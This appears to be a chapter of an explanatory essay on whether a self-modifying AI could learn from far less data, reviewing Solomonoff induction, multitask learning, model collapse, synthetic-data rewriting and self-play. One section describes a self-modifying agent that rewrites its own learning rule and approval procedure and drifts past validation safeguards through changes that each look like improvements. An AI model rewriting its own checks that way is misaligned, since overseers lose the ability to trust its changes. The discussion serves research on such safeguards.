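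Jonathan Baxter showed how a learner can get this prior knowledge from data in *Learning Internal Representations* (1995). He considered a learner facing many tasks from a common source, such as recognizing different handwritten characters, and looking for features that help with all of them. When it learns *n* tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each grows as

a + b/n

where *b* reflects the difficulty of finding the shared features and *a* the difficulty of one task once the features are available. A learner that treats the tasks separately needs on the order of *a* + *b* examples for each. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 10,000, and constant factors are ignored, a single task takes 10,100 examples, but 100 tasks learned together take 200 each. After training on enough tasks (a number that grows in proportion to *b*), the learner needs only about 100 examples for a new one.

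This is probably the best theoretical case that self-modification could greatly improve sample efficiency. A system could test learning rules on thousands of tasks it already has, keep the rule that learns fastest, and then learn a new task from a hundredth of the data. This saving depends on the data from the earlier tasks, and Baxter's guarantee covers only new tasks from the same source. A system that tuned its rule on programming problems might learn the next programming problem from a handful of examples but still need thousands of observations in a chemistry laboratory.

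### Solomonoff's ideal learner

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a learner whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its observations. It gives a program of length *K* bits a weight of about 2^−*K*, so shorter programs count for more. It predicts by a weighted vote of the programs and discards any that conflict with what it observes. No real machine can do this, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, but the method sets a standard for real learners.

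Its guarantee follows from the weights. Suppose the world is a program that outputs a fixed series of 0s and 1s. The combined prediction gives the actual series a probability of at least that program's weight, 2^−*K*, so the total loss, measured as −log₂ *p*, never exceeds *K* bits. Each time the learner predicts the wrong symbol, it had given the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to the loss. It therefore makes at most *K* mistakes. For worlds that involve chance, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected squared error of the predicted probabilities is at most (ln 2/2) × *K*, where *K* is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If *K* is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347.

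Even this learner needs observations. If the world's program contains 1,000 bits set by coin tosses, any predictor will get about 500 of them wrong on average as they appear. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. If a drug is harmless for five years and then causes liver damage, a simpler program that treats it as always harmless fits the data until the damage appears, and the ideal learner might well prefer that program until then. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If translating from one language to another takes a 1,000-bit program, the choice of language can add up to 1,000 bits to the bound, so the learner still needs a suitable starting assumption, in this case a suitable language.

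For a self-modifying AI, the size of *K* matters more than the form of the bound. The basic laws of physics may fit into a short program, but a program that also reproduced a particular patient's body, or a country's shoppers, would be far longer.

### How close real predictors come

Zenil and colleagues tested a version of this idea that a computer can run in a small experiment. They listed 11,250 mechanisms for producing binary sequences and selected 48 whose early output was ambiguous. Each predictor saw 16 bits of a sequence and had to continue it. Some predictors searched the list for mechanisms that fitted those bits, while others, including a small transformer, had only the 16 bits to train on.

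| Predictor | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Mechanisms identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54.4% | 0% |
| Fitting mechanisms, weighted equally | 74.8% | 16.7% |
| Fitting mechanisms, weighted by program length | 65.4% | 10.4% |
| Fitting mechanisms, weighted by another measure of complexity | 71.7% | 37.5% |

So a better rule got much more from the same 16 bits. But the comparison favors the searching predictors, which had a list containing the right answer, while the transformer had no such list. The preference for short programs, which is central to Solomonoff's method, did worse here than no preference.

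In a second experiment the predictors began with eight bits and received another in each of 14 rounds. When the system supplied the extra bits from its own predictions, its accuracy stayed at 53.8%, although its beliefs remained perfectly consistent with the evidence it had accepted. When the extra bits were true values from random positions, accuracy reached 99.0%. When the system asked for the position it was least sure about, it identified all 48 mechanisms, after about five rounds on average compared with seven for random positions. That makes about 13 observed bits in total. Picking out one of 11,250 equally likely mechanisms takes 13.5 bits, so a still better rule would have had little left to save. (The match is only approximate, because the researchers did not choose the 48 targets at random.)

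Zenil and colleagues (2026) also tested 26 versions, or checkpoints, of real language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on predicting sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models against a set of 177,591 small programs. Each program either repeats a digit or short pattern, or computes each digit from the last one or two. The simplest programs, which repeat one digit, take 3.58 bits each to specify and the most complex take 20.43, so each of the simplest has about 117,000 times the weight of each of the most complex.

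The test compares each model with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A weighted vote that gives this code a tenth of the total weight can't fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it on any sequence. The program-based reference predictor fell 3.316 bits behind. All 26 language models did worse on their worst 24-digit sequences, with deficits ranging from 4.5 to 128 bits and a median of 36.5. On 256-digit sequences, the deficits of the three models nearest the bound levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, while those of three others kept growing.

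These results suggest that current models waste evidence that a better rule could use, at least on sequences of this kind, but they do not show how much. The threshold of 3.32 bits depends on choosing one tenth as the weight, and a model could have a similar guarantee with a larger constant, as the three that settled may have. The worst sequences for those three were random digits, which had no program to find. The researchers also had to ignore any probability that a model gave to anything other than the three digits, which for one checkpoint was up to 83% of the total. An apparent trend with model size changed when they put spaces between the digits. The models had learned from text, and the test measured prediction within a single prompt, not the amount of data that training requires. None of them was a frontier model or could rewrite its own learning rule.

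### When self-modification removes the guarantee

The better rules described so far shorten the list of hypotheses or weight it better. A system that rewrites itself could also lengthen the list, and *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* examines how this affects its need for data (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; journal version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, 2026). The agent in the paper can change its learning algorithm, its hypotheses, its architecture, the computer it runs on, and its procedure for approving changes. It makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, a score that may depend on how well the agent fits the data it already has.

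Their theorem concerns distribution-free learnability, where a fixed number of examples is enough to bring the error below a given ε, whatever the distribution of the questions. Learnability in this sense survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity, or VC dimension, of the sets of hypotheses the agent can reach. If that limit is *K*, the usual bound on the number of examples needed holds with *K* as the capacity, however often the agent rewrites itself. If there is no limit, then for any number *k* the agent can reach a set of hypotheses with capacity *k*, which requires a number of examples proportional to *k*/ε, so no fixed number is always enough.

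The capacity limit has to cover all the reachable hypotheses taken together. Otherwise, an agent could look at its data, write a new set containing just one hypothesis that fits the data perfectly, and report a capacity of zero. The proof prevents this by requiring a single family of hypotheses, fixed in advance and limited in capacity, that contains every set the agent may adopt.

An agent could cross the boundary through changes that all look like improvements. Suppose it classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. Polynomials of degree *k* have a VC dimension of *k* + 1, so a polynomial of degree 149 can fit any labels on 150 training points, including wrong ones. If the agent's utility rewards a good fit and adds even a slight bonus for capacity, each increase in degree provably raises the utility, so the agent never has a reason to stop. It eventually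 fits the old data perfectly, but its predictions for new points become unreliable. Wang and colleagues use the bonus to prove that this will happen, but an agent without one could also cross the boundary if nothing capped its capacity.

Their safeguard consists of two gates that every change must pass:

1. The error on a separate validation set must fall by more than 2ε_V + τ, where ε_V is the possible error of measurement and τ is a safety margin.
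2. The new hypotheses must belong to the fixed family with capacity at most *K*(*m*), a cap that may rise with the amount of training data *m*.

The old and new error rates may each be off by up to ε_V, so a measured fall of more than 2ε_V + τ means, with high probability, a real fall of at least τ. An agent with a true error of 30%, a lowest achievable error of 10% and a margin τ of 1 percentage point can therefore accept at most 20 changes.

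The first gate also shows how data could limit the speed of self-improvement. The measurement error ε_V is proportional to √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the number of validation examples. With a constant factor of 1, *K* = 30, δ = 0.05 and *n* = 10,000, ε_V is 5.7 percentage points, so a change has to cut the measured error by more than 11 points to pass. Confirming improvements a tenth as large takes 100 times as many examples. The agent can reuse the same validation set only if it fixed the family and the thresholds before seeing that set. An agent that rewrites its own gates in response to the results needs fresh data or a special procedure for reusing the old data. This worst-case calculation is stricter than ordinary engineering practice, in which developers routinely accept smaller gains on weaker evidence.

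The 2025 version includes two small experiments. In the first, an agent could keep raising the degree of a polynomial classifier, up to 30, using 150 training and 60 validation examples. Its error on new data was 0.350 with both gates and 0.409 without them, averaged over five runs on a task where 35% of the labels were flipped at random. The listed cap of 31 is the capacity of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. If Wang and colleagues counted capacity that way, the second gate never rejected anything, and the improvement came entirely from the validation gate. In the second experiment, the set of hypotheses was fixed and the agent could only continue training. Stopping early kept the gap between training and test error small, but this is weaker evidence of good learning, since a model that has barely trained also has a small gap.

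The guarantees assume that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A self-modifying AI would tend to violate this assumption by choosing its own training data and by acting in a world that changes, partly in response to it. Wang and colleagues note that their guarantees may fail if the agent uses labels or validation results to select examples and doesn't correct for the selection. They prove their results for changes to one component at a time and leave the capacity of combined changes largely to future work.

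A learner can still learn without a distribution-free guarantee. Solomonoff's learner considers every program, so its capacity is infinite, yet its total error is limited. That limit depends on the complexity of the actual world, whereas Wang and colleagues want one number of examples that is enough for all worlds. Large neural networks also often predict well despite having far more capacity than the classical bounds would allow. Wang and colleagues reply that a single oversized model may be fine, but that risk accumulates over hundreds of changes. Their polynomial experiment is too small to show that this happens in modern systems.

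They also show that if the set of hypotheses has infinite capacity, no change to the training algorithm alone can restore the guarantee. Moving to a faster general-purpose computer, they find, makes the calculation finish sooner but doesn't change the number of examples needed.

### Could an ideal reasoner infer physics from a falling apple?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the boldest claim about how little data a superior learner would need. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a binary code, one bit per second, and a human civilization full of people as intelligent as Einstein analyses the message. The first instalment has 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. After years of work, the scientists' two leading theories are that the bits depict objects in a five-dimensional space and that they encode a cellular automaton. They eventually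 work out the physics of the senders' world and outwit them.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein extracted only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite. He accepts that a limit exists, since one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that people assume this limit is near human performance when it may be far beyond it.

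The three frames contain more than enough bits to write down the equations of general relativity, but essentially no information about whether that theory or Newton's is right. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam, with 640 × 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contain 22 million bits, but nearly all of them concern the colour of the apple, the lighting and the noise in the camera. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes the predictions of Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is less than a nanometre, while a single pixel might cover a millimetre. A minute adjustment to the assumed strength of gravity would hide the difference anyway.

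The remaining question is how much weight each theory starts with. Solomonoff's learner considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so the claim is true in a sense that has little to do with the apple. If relativity takes 100 bits more to specify than Newton's theory, it begins at odds of about 10^30 to one against, and observations that both theories predict equally well do not change those odds. The blogger titotal discussed the claim in a 2023 essay, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Sceptics have argued that anyone simulating an apple in a room would use Newton's equations, which are shorter and easier to compute, and that the case for relativity depends on facts such as the finite speed of light, which a few frames do not reveal. Defenders have answered that quantum field theory almost requires gravity to behave like relativity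 when it is weak. That may be so, but a reasoner with only a webcam would first need evidence for quantum theory.

More modest inferences seem feasible. A clever programmer with an unlabelled video file could probably work out that it describes a grid of cells with three numbers each, and a much better reasoner might go on to infer three-dimensional space, light and shadow. The story is also less extreme than its moral, because its scientists have millions of bits and still need new data to settle the main questions. Years of analysis rule out neither theory, but the first 128 bits of the second instalment, which arrives ten years after the first, count heavily against the cellular automaton. The third instalment forces a major revision of the remaining theory.

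The history of relativity supports part of Yudkowsky's case. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein gave the first convincing explanation in 1915. A better reasoner might have found it decades earlier without new observations. Today's archives may contain the data for similar discoveries, which would fit the AI researcher David Rein's conjecture that existing data would suffice. But the reasoner would still have needed the records of Mercury, which astronomers had spent generations collecting.

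## Experiments with recycled, rewritten and repeated training text

The records of Mercury's orbit held evidence for a new theory of gravity decades before anyone used that evidence. Ordinary text may also hold more than current training extracts from it. Researchers have tested this by limiting the supply of original text and varying how models use it. In some experiments, each model trains on the previous model's output. In others, a model rewrites existing documents, or trains on the same documents many times, with computing power added for as long as it helps.

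### How rare cases vanish

The first design can produce model collapse, the loss of accuracy or diversity over generations of training on model output. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Part of the paper's explanation depends only on sampling, so it would apply even to a model that learned its training text perfectly.

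Suppose that a collection of 10,000 sentences mentions a certain rare disease once. A model learns every frequency in the collection exactly and generates 10,000 new sentences, which become the only training text for the next model. On average, one of them mentions the disease, but the number varies, and the chance of no mention is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, the next model gives the disease a probability of zero, and it cannot reappear in later generations. If two sentences mention the disease, it becomes twice as common, and the next model samples from that doubled frequency. The probability that the disease has vanished is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A disease that starts with ten mentions is almost certain to survive the first generation, but still has an 18% chance of vanishing within ten.

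Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation, the width of the curve eventually shrinks to zero. Real models can introduce further errors because they are too simple for their data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, or because the training procedure favours certain solutions however much data there is.

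Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. Further training on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The model then read the articles in 64-token blocks and wrote a 64-token continuation of each. These continuations became the training text for the next generation. Models trained without any original text in the later rounds predicted real articles less well, though they still learned part of the task. The decline was minor when each round included a random 10% of the original text.

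Later generations of the model produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced some that the first model would almost never have generated, so errors accumulated while rare cases disappeared. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a continuation about something translated into more than 100 languages. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably contributed to the loss of variety. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to leave out unusual wording even when the model has learned it.

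### Keeping the original text

In the version without original text, each new dataset replaced the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to them. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. In each generation the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. A fresh model then trained either on that collection alone or on everything so far, including the original stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment measured drift from a given collection, not from human writing.)

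When new text replaced old, the loss on held-out stories rose over the generations at every model size. When the text accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger amount of text does not explain the difference, because the loss still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers let a purely synthetic collection grow to the same size. Replacing the text raised the loss more when the models wrote at a low temperature, a setting that favours the likeliest words.

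Accumulation also kept the loss roughly constant over eight generations of models that produce the shapes of molecules. But with pictures of faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

A simple statistical model shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship between *d* input numbers and a noisy output, using T data points with noise of variance σ². It then generates T new outputs, with fresh noise, for the next generation. The error of the first fit is

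E₁ = σ²*d* / (T − *d* − 1)

If each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is *n* × E₁, because each fit adds its own error to the earlier ones. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the collection when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ⋯), which never exceeds 1.645 × E₁. The error for a purely synthetic collection that grows at the same rate is between the other two. It follows 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯, which rises slowly but without limit.

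| Error relative to the first fit | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace the data with a growing synthetic collection | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| Keep all data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

### Disputes over what counts as collapse

In this statistical model, accumulation prevents runaway error, but the fit ends up worse than it was at the start. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, which accumulation avoids. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the error with what the same amount of natural data would have achieved. Accumulation fails badly by this definition, because a hundred batches of natural data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of E₁ (if T is much larger than *d*),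 while a hundred accumulated batches leave an error over 160 times as large.

The definition does not settle whether accumulation prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays it, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a theoretical result that accumulation prevents it only under certain regularity conditions.

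There seems to be no single safe share of original data. Keeping 10% was nearly enough to prevent degradation in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. But *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors still built up in diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, when each round's training data contained 10% fresh samples. The learned distribution spread out over the generations instead of narrowing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. That claim depends on sampling and training errors as well as on the theory of closed loops.

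Replacement poorly describes how developers build training collections. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, presumably with human and machine-written text accumulating together. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic design that adds new human text in every generation, but as a falling share of the total. Developers also filter their text, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the study of filtering for later work.

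A self-modifying AI might not train itself the way today's developers train models. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes two training loops. In the first, every generation starts from the same base model. In the second, which the paper treats as closer to real use, each generation inherits the weights of the previous one. A system that kept updating itself on its own output would resemble the second loop. It could still keep the original text and reuse it, and the experiments so far are a good reason to do so.

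### Rewriting web text

When a model rewrites a web page, the original text partly determines the result. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text came from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, without further filtering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrote some pages in clear, Wikipedia-like prose and others as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics from the archive. The researchers measured how well the trained models predicted held-out English text from a wide range of sources.

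Training on rewritten pages alone gave no clear advantage over training on ordinary ones. But models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in the larger runs. Training on textbooks alone led to notably higher loss. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook natural text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds textbooks did worse throughout. In a finer search, the best share of clear rewritten prose was about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

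The comparison with unfiltered web pages probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, since part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages that a good filter would have removed. The study is evidence against the idea that any synthetic text must damage a model, but it covers only one round of synthetic training, so it cannot show what would happen over many generations.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger natural baseline. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores across 12 benchmarks. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, rewrote high-quality web pages into four formats. Models trained on the original pages scored 11.82, and models trained on DCLM, the best natural collection, scored 13.77.

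| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web pages clearly helped in three of the four formats. In the fourth, mathematics problems, the difference was 0.11 points, which is smaller than the variation Niklaus and colleagues found between repeated runs. The web pages mainly raised scores on tests of everyday reasoning and language, where the rewritten text was weak. For instance, a model trained partly on tables beat the DCLM model by 18.72 points on a reading test but scored 7.66 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, compared with 9.25 for DCLM.

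When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat the natural baseline. Shares between 60% and 80% did best, far above the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts ordinary text, which favours training on ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions, and they warn that training on text in a benchmark's format can raise scores even if the text is no better in general.

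Their most encouraging result for a system with limited data came from rewriting poor web pages. Models trained only on poor pages scored 8.83, and models trained only on good pages scored 11.82. When half the training text was good pages and half was poor pages that Gemma had rewritten as tutorials, the score was 12.99. Rewriting had recovered something useful from text that a filter would have thrown away. But the score was only 9.63 when raw poor pages replaced the good ones.

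### What the rewriting model already knew

The generators were trained on much more text than the models they helped to train. Kang and colleagues, for example, compared generators from the Llama 3 family by training new models on 5 billion tokens. If Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training set was 3,000 times as large. Anything the generator added from its own knowledge was outside data for the new model, so a gain from rewriting does not prove that everything the new model learned was in the original pages.

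Larger generators produce better training text only up to a point, which suggests that the generator's knowledge is not the main cause of the benefit. Kang and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote text better than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion one and was worse at producing clear prose. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar limit at a smaller generator size. When they trained a new model with 6.2 billion parameters, it scored 14.39 with text from a 270-million-parameter generator, 16.85 with a 1-billion one, 17.06 with a 12-billion one and 16.69 with a 27-billion one.

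Skill at rewriting and variety of output seem to matter more than size. The best generator was SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters whose training had included examples of rewriting. In one sample, only 68% of its mathematics problems came with complete solutions, compared with 100% for Qwen 3, an Alibaba model of the same size. But Qwen's output was repetitive. In a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 texts opened with the same word, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. These results weaken the explanation based on the generator's knowledge but don't rule it out, since even a small generator was trained on far more text than the new model.

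### Repeating a fixed text with unlimited computing power

In the third design, the model trains on a fixed text, with no generator to bring in knowledge from elsewhere, and the researchers use as much computing power as helps. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formula in which each extra pass over the same text lowers the loss by less than the one before. In practice, too many passes can raise the loss, because the model starts to memorize its training text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left out most such runs when they fitted the formula.

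Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for ways to prevent this harm. They gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text. Under the standard approach, which combines repetition with larger models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then strengthened weight decay, which makes the learning rule shrink every parameter slightly at each step. In simplified form, the rule becomes

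θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

where λ is the strength of the decay. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, which makes it harder to memorize accidents of the text. Developers usually set λ to about 0.1, but for the larger models the best value was 3.2. With a step size η of 0.001, each step then removes 0.32% of every parameter instead of 0.01%. With this change, larger models did better again, at every size tested.

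The second improvement was an ensemble, a set of models that train separately on the same text and combine their predictions. Each model starts from different random weights and reads the text in a different order. One theory is that ensembles help because text offers several useful clues for the same prediction, and each model tends to learn only some of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the researchers expected from a single model of any size.

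Kim and colleagues express these gains as a data saving, which is how many times more text the standard approach would need to reach the same loss. Their extrapolated figures are estimates for models and ensembles of unlimited size.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Saving with trained models | Extrapolated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

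The measured 3.75-fold saving in data came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. At the extrapolated 5.17-fold saving, the standard approach would need just over a billion tokens to match what the best method could achieve with 200 million. The gain looks smaller when measured by loss. The best loss falls from 3.75 to 3.17 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the fitted curves suggest that about 1.9 nats would remain however much text the model had. The method therefore removes a little under a third of the loss that unlimited text could remove.

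Both changes improve the learning procedure, and a self-modifying AI could discover such changes and apply them to itself. How much they would help a frontier model is uncertain. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a saving of over 5 times at every scale, and they predict from their curves that it will persist. But the Llama 3 training set is more than 9,000 times larger than their largest.

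Kim and colleagues also trained an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.58% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.23%. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. Some of the reduction comes from better training settings, because the 73-billion-token model used the settings of an earlier study. With 4 billion tokens, using fewer examples per training step alone raised a single model's average from 30.59% to 34.48%.

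### Learning from a model's own samples

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate one. Eight models with 300 million parameters each generated synthetic text, and a new model of that size was trained on this text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single 300-million-parameter model.

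They then did the same with a single teacher. A 300-million-parameter model wrote text, and a new model of the same size and design trained on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model clearly outperformed its teacher, and its loss was about as low as the researchers expected from a single model of unlimited size with strong weight decay. The experiment used no larger model, verifier or new documents. It may have avoided model collapse because the original text stayed in the mixture and there was only one round of generating text and training on it.

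The gain does not conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the original text held more information than the teacher had learned to use. According to one explanation that Kim and colleagues cite, the new model learns some clues from the teacher's text and finds others itself, so it acts like an ensemble of two models compressed into one. A later experiment in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. As ensembles of models that had learned from such teachers grew, their loss approached 3.32, almost the same as the 3.31 for ensembles of ordinary models. Training on a teacher's samples had therefore improved a single model without increasing how much a large ensemble could learn from the text.

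### Turning one document into a longer one

The 2026 study also combined fixed data with rewriting. Models with 300 million parameters again had only 200 million tokens of web text, from 164,000 documents, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each document up to 32 times. The comparison model, which already used strong weight decay, had a loss of 3.55. The improvement from adding rewrites was levelling off by 32 per document, when the loss was 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much original text.

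The saving grew when the researchers joined related texts into what they call a megadocument. In one version, all the rewrites of a document come before the original, which raised the saving to 1.64 times. This order worked better than putting the original first, perhaps because reconstructing a detailed document from loose summaries is harder than summarizing it. The epiplexity experiment with chess games had a similar result. In the other version, Llama divided each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how each piece leads to the next, which raised the saving to 1.80 times.

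The generator behind these savings had been trained on about 75,000 times as much text as the new model. Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think its knowledge was not the main cause. The benefit grew when they made the new model five times larger, which brought it closer to the generator in ability. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved its performance on a factual task by training on its own rewrites of a limited set of documents. That experiment is better evidence for self-improvement than the megadocuments, because the generator and the learner were the same model. But the model had already been trained on trillions of tokens of other text, and it needed the documents for the new facts.

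### The comparison with children

People usually cite children as evidence that much better learning from language is possible. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the early teens. The 200 million tokens in Kim and colleagues' experiments are about 150 million words, so their models received somewhat more than a child does. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times what a child hears. Even if the fivefold saving applied at that scale, the model would need more than 20,000 times as many words as a child hears.

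This comparison shows that a learner can master a first language without trillions of words, but it does not measure how much data a better learning rule could save. Llama 3 was trained on text about law, chemistry and programming in many languages, and no teenager knows all of that. Children also inherit a brain shaped by evolution. They see and touch the things people talk about and get replies when they speak, so other kinds of outside data replace some of the missing words. The BabyLM challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, narrows the comparison by asking entrants to train language models on about as many words as a child might encounter.

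### Equal loss with unequal knowledge

These experiments measure data savings by average performance on familiar kinds of text, but two models with the same average loss may have learned different facts. Suppose one model trains in the standard way on a billion tokens, while an ensemble reaches the same loss with 200 million of them. If the name of a town's mayor appears only in the other 800 million, only the first model could have learned it. The ensemble makes up the difference by predicting grammar, style and common facts better.

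The ensemble could not learn the mayor's name from more passes over the 200 million tokens, more weight decay or more models, unless other documents implied it. A rewriting model could supply the name if its own training data included it, but that would be outside data. If nobody had written the name down, someone would have to ask in the town.

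## Experiments in which models set and grade their own tasks

The models in the recycled-text experiments learned from original, rewritten or repeated documents. Other researchers have tried to train models without new documents after pre-training. Their models invent exercises, attempt them and train on the results, much as AlphaZero trained on games against itself. The rules of chess determine who has won, but an invented exercise comes with no such rule, so the training depends heavily on what grades the answers.

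### One task from start to finish

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles in self-play: a proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, and a verifier judges the attempt. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model as both proposer and solver. Its verifier was a Python interpreter, which runs Python code.

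Each task consists of a program, an input, and an output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and the interpreter runs the program on the input to produce the output. The solver must then work out a hidden part of the task.

In one task that the model invented, the program takes a list of numbers and a target. It keeps a running total of the list, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. The interpreter ran this program on the proposer's input and got 1. The solver received the program and the output, and had to find an input that would produce that output. It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After a few more failures it tried 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The totals are then 2, 1 and 2. The last total exceeds the middle one by 1, so the program returns the middle one, which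 is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the solver's answer counted as correct because it gave the right output.

Other tasks hide the output, or hide the program and ask the solver to write one from a description and some examples. When the program is hidden, the interpreter tests the solver's program on examples the solver has not seen. Before any task enters training, the system runs the program to check that it finishes without an error, rejects code that uses certain risky software packages, and runs the program again to check that the output stays the same.

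The solver earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on *r*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − *r*, or 0 if *r* is 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75, and if it succeeds in six, the reward is 0.25. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver solves only rarely.

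### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The scores below average the two subjects.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

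The models trained only on code, yet their mathematics scores improved more than their coding scores. For the 7-billion-parameter coder model, the mathematics average rose by 15.2 points and the coding average by 5.0.

Zhao and colleagues stress that their coder model scored 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size, even though the earlier model had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But the earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, and Absolute Zero raised that version only to 46.8, 1.8 points below the earlier model's score. Among models that started from the coder version, Absolute Zero's 50.4 was well above the next best score, 44.3. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the general model scores 46.7, so Absolute Zero roughly matched the company's usual further training.

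Most of the improvement did not require training the model to propose tasks. When the researchers prompted the general model for tasks but trained it only to solve them, it still reached 45.4.

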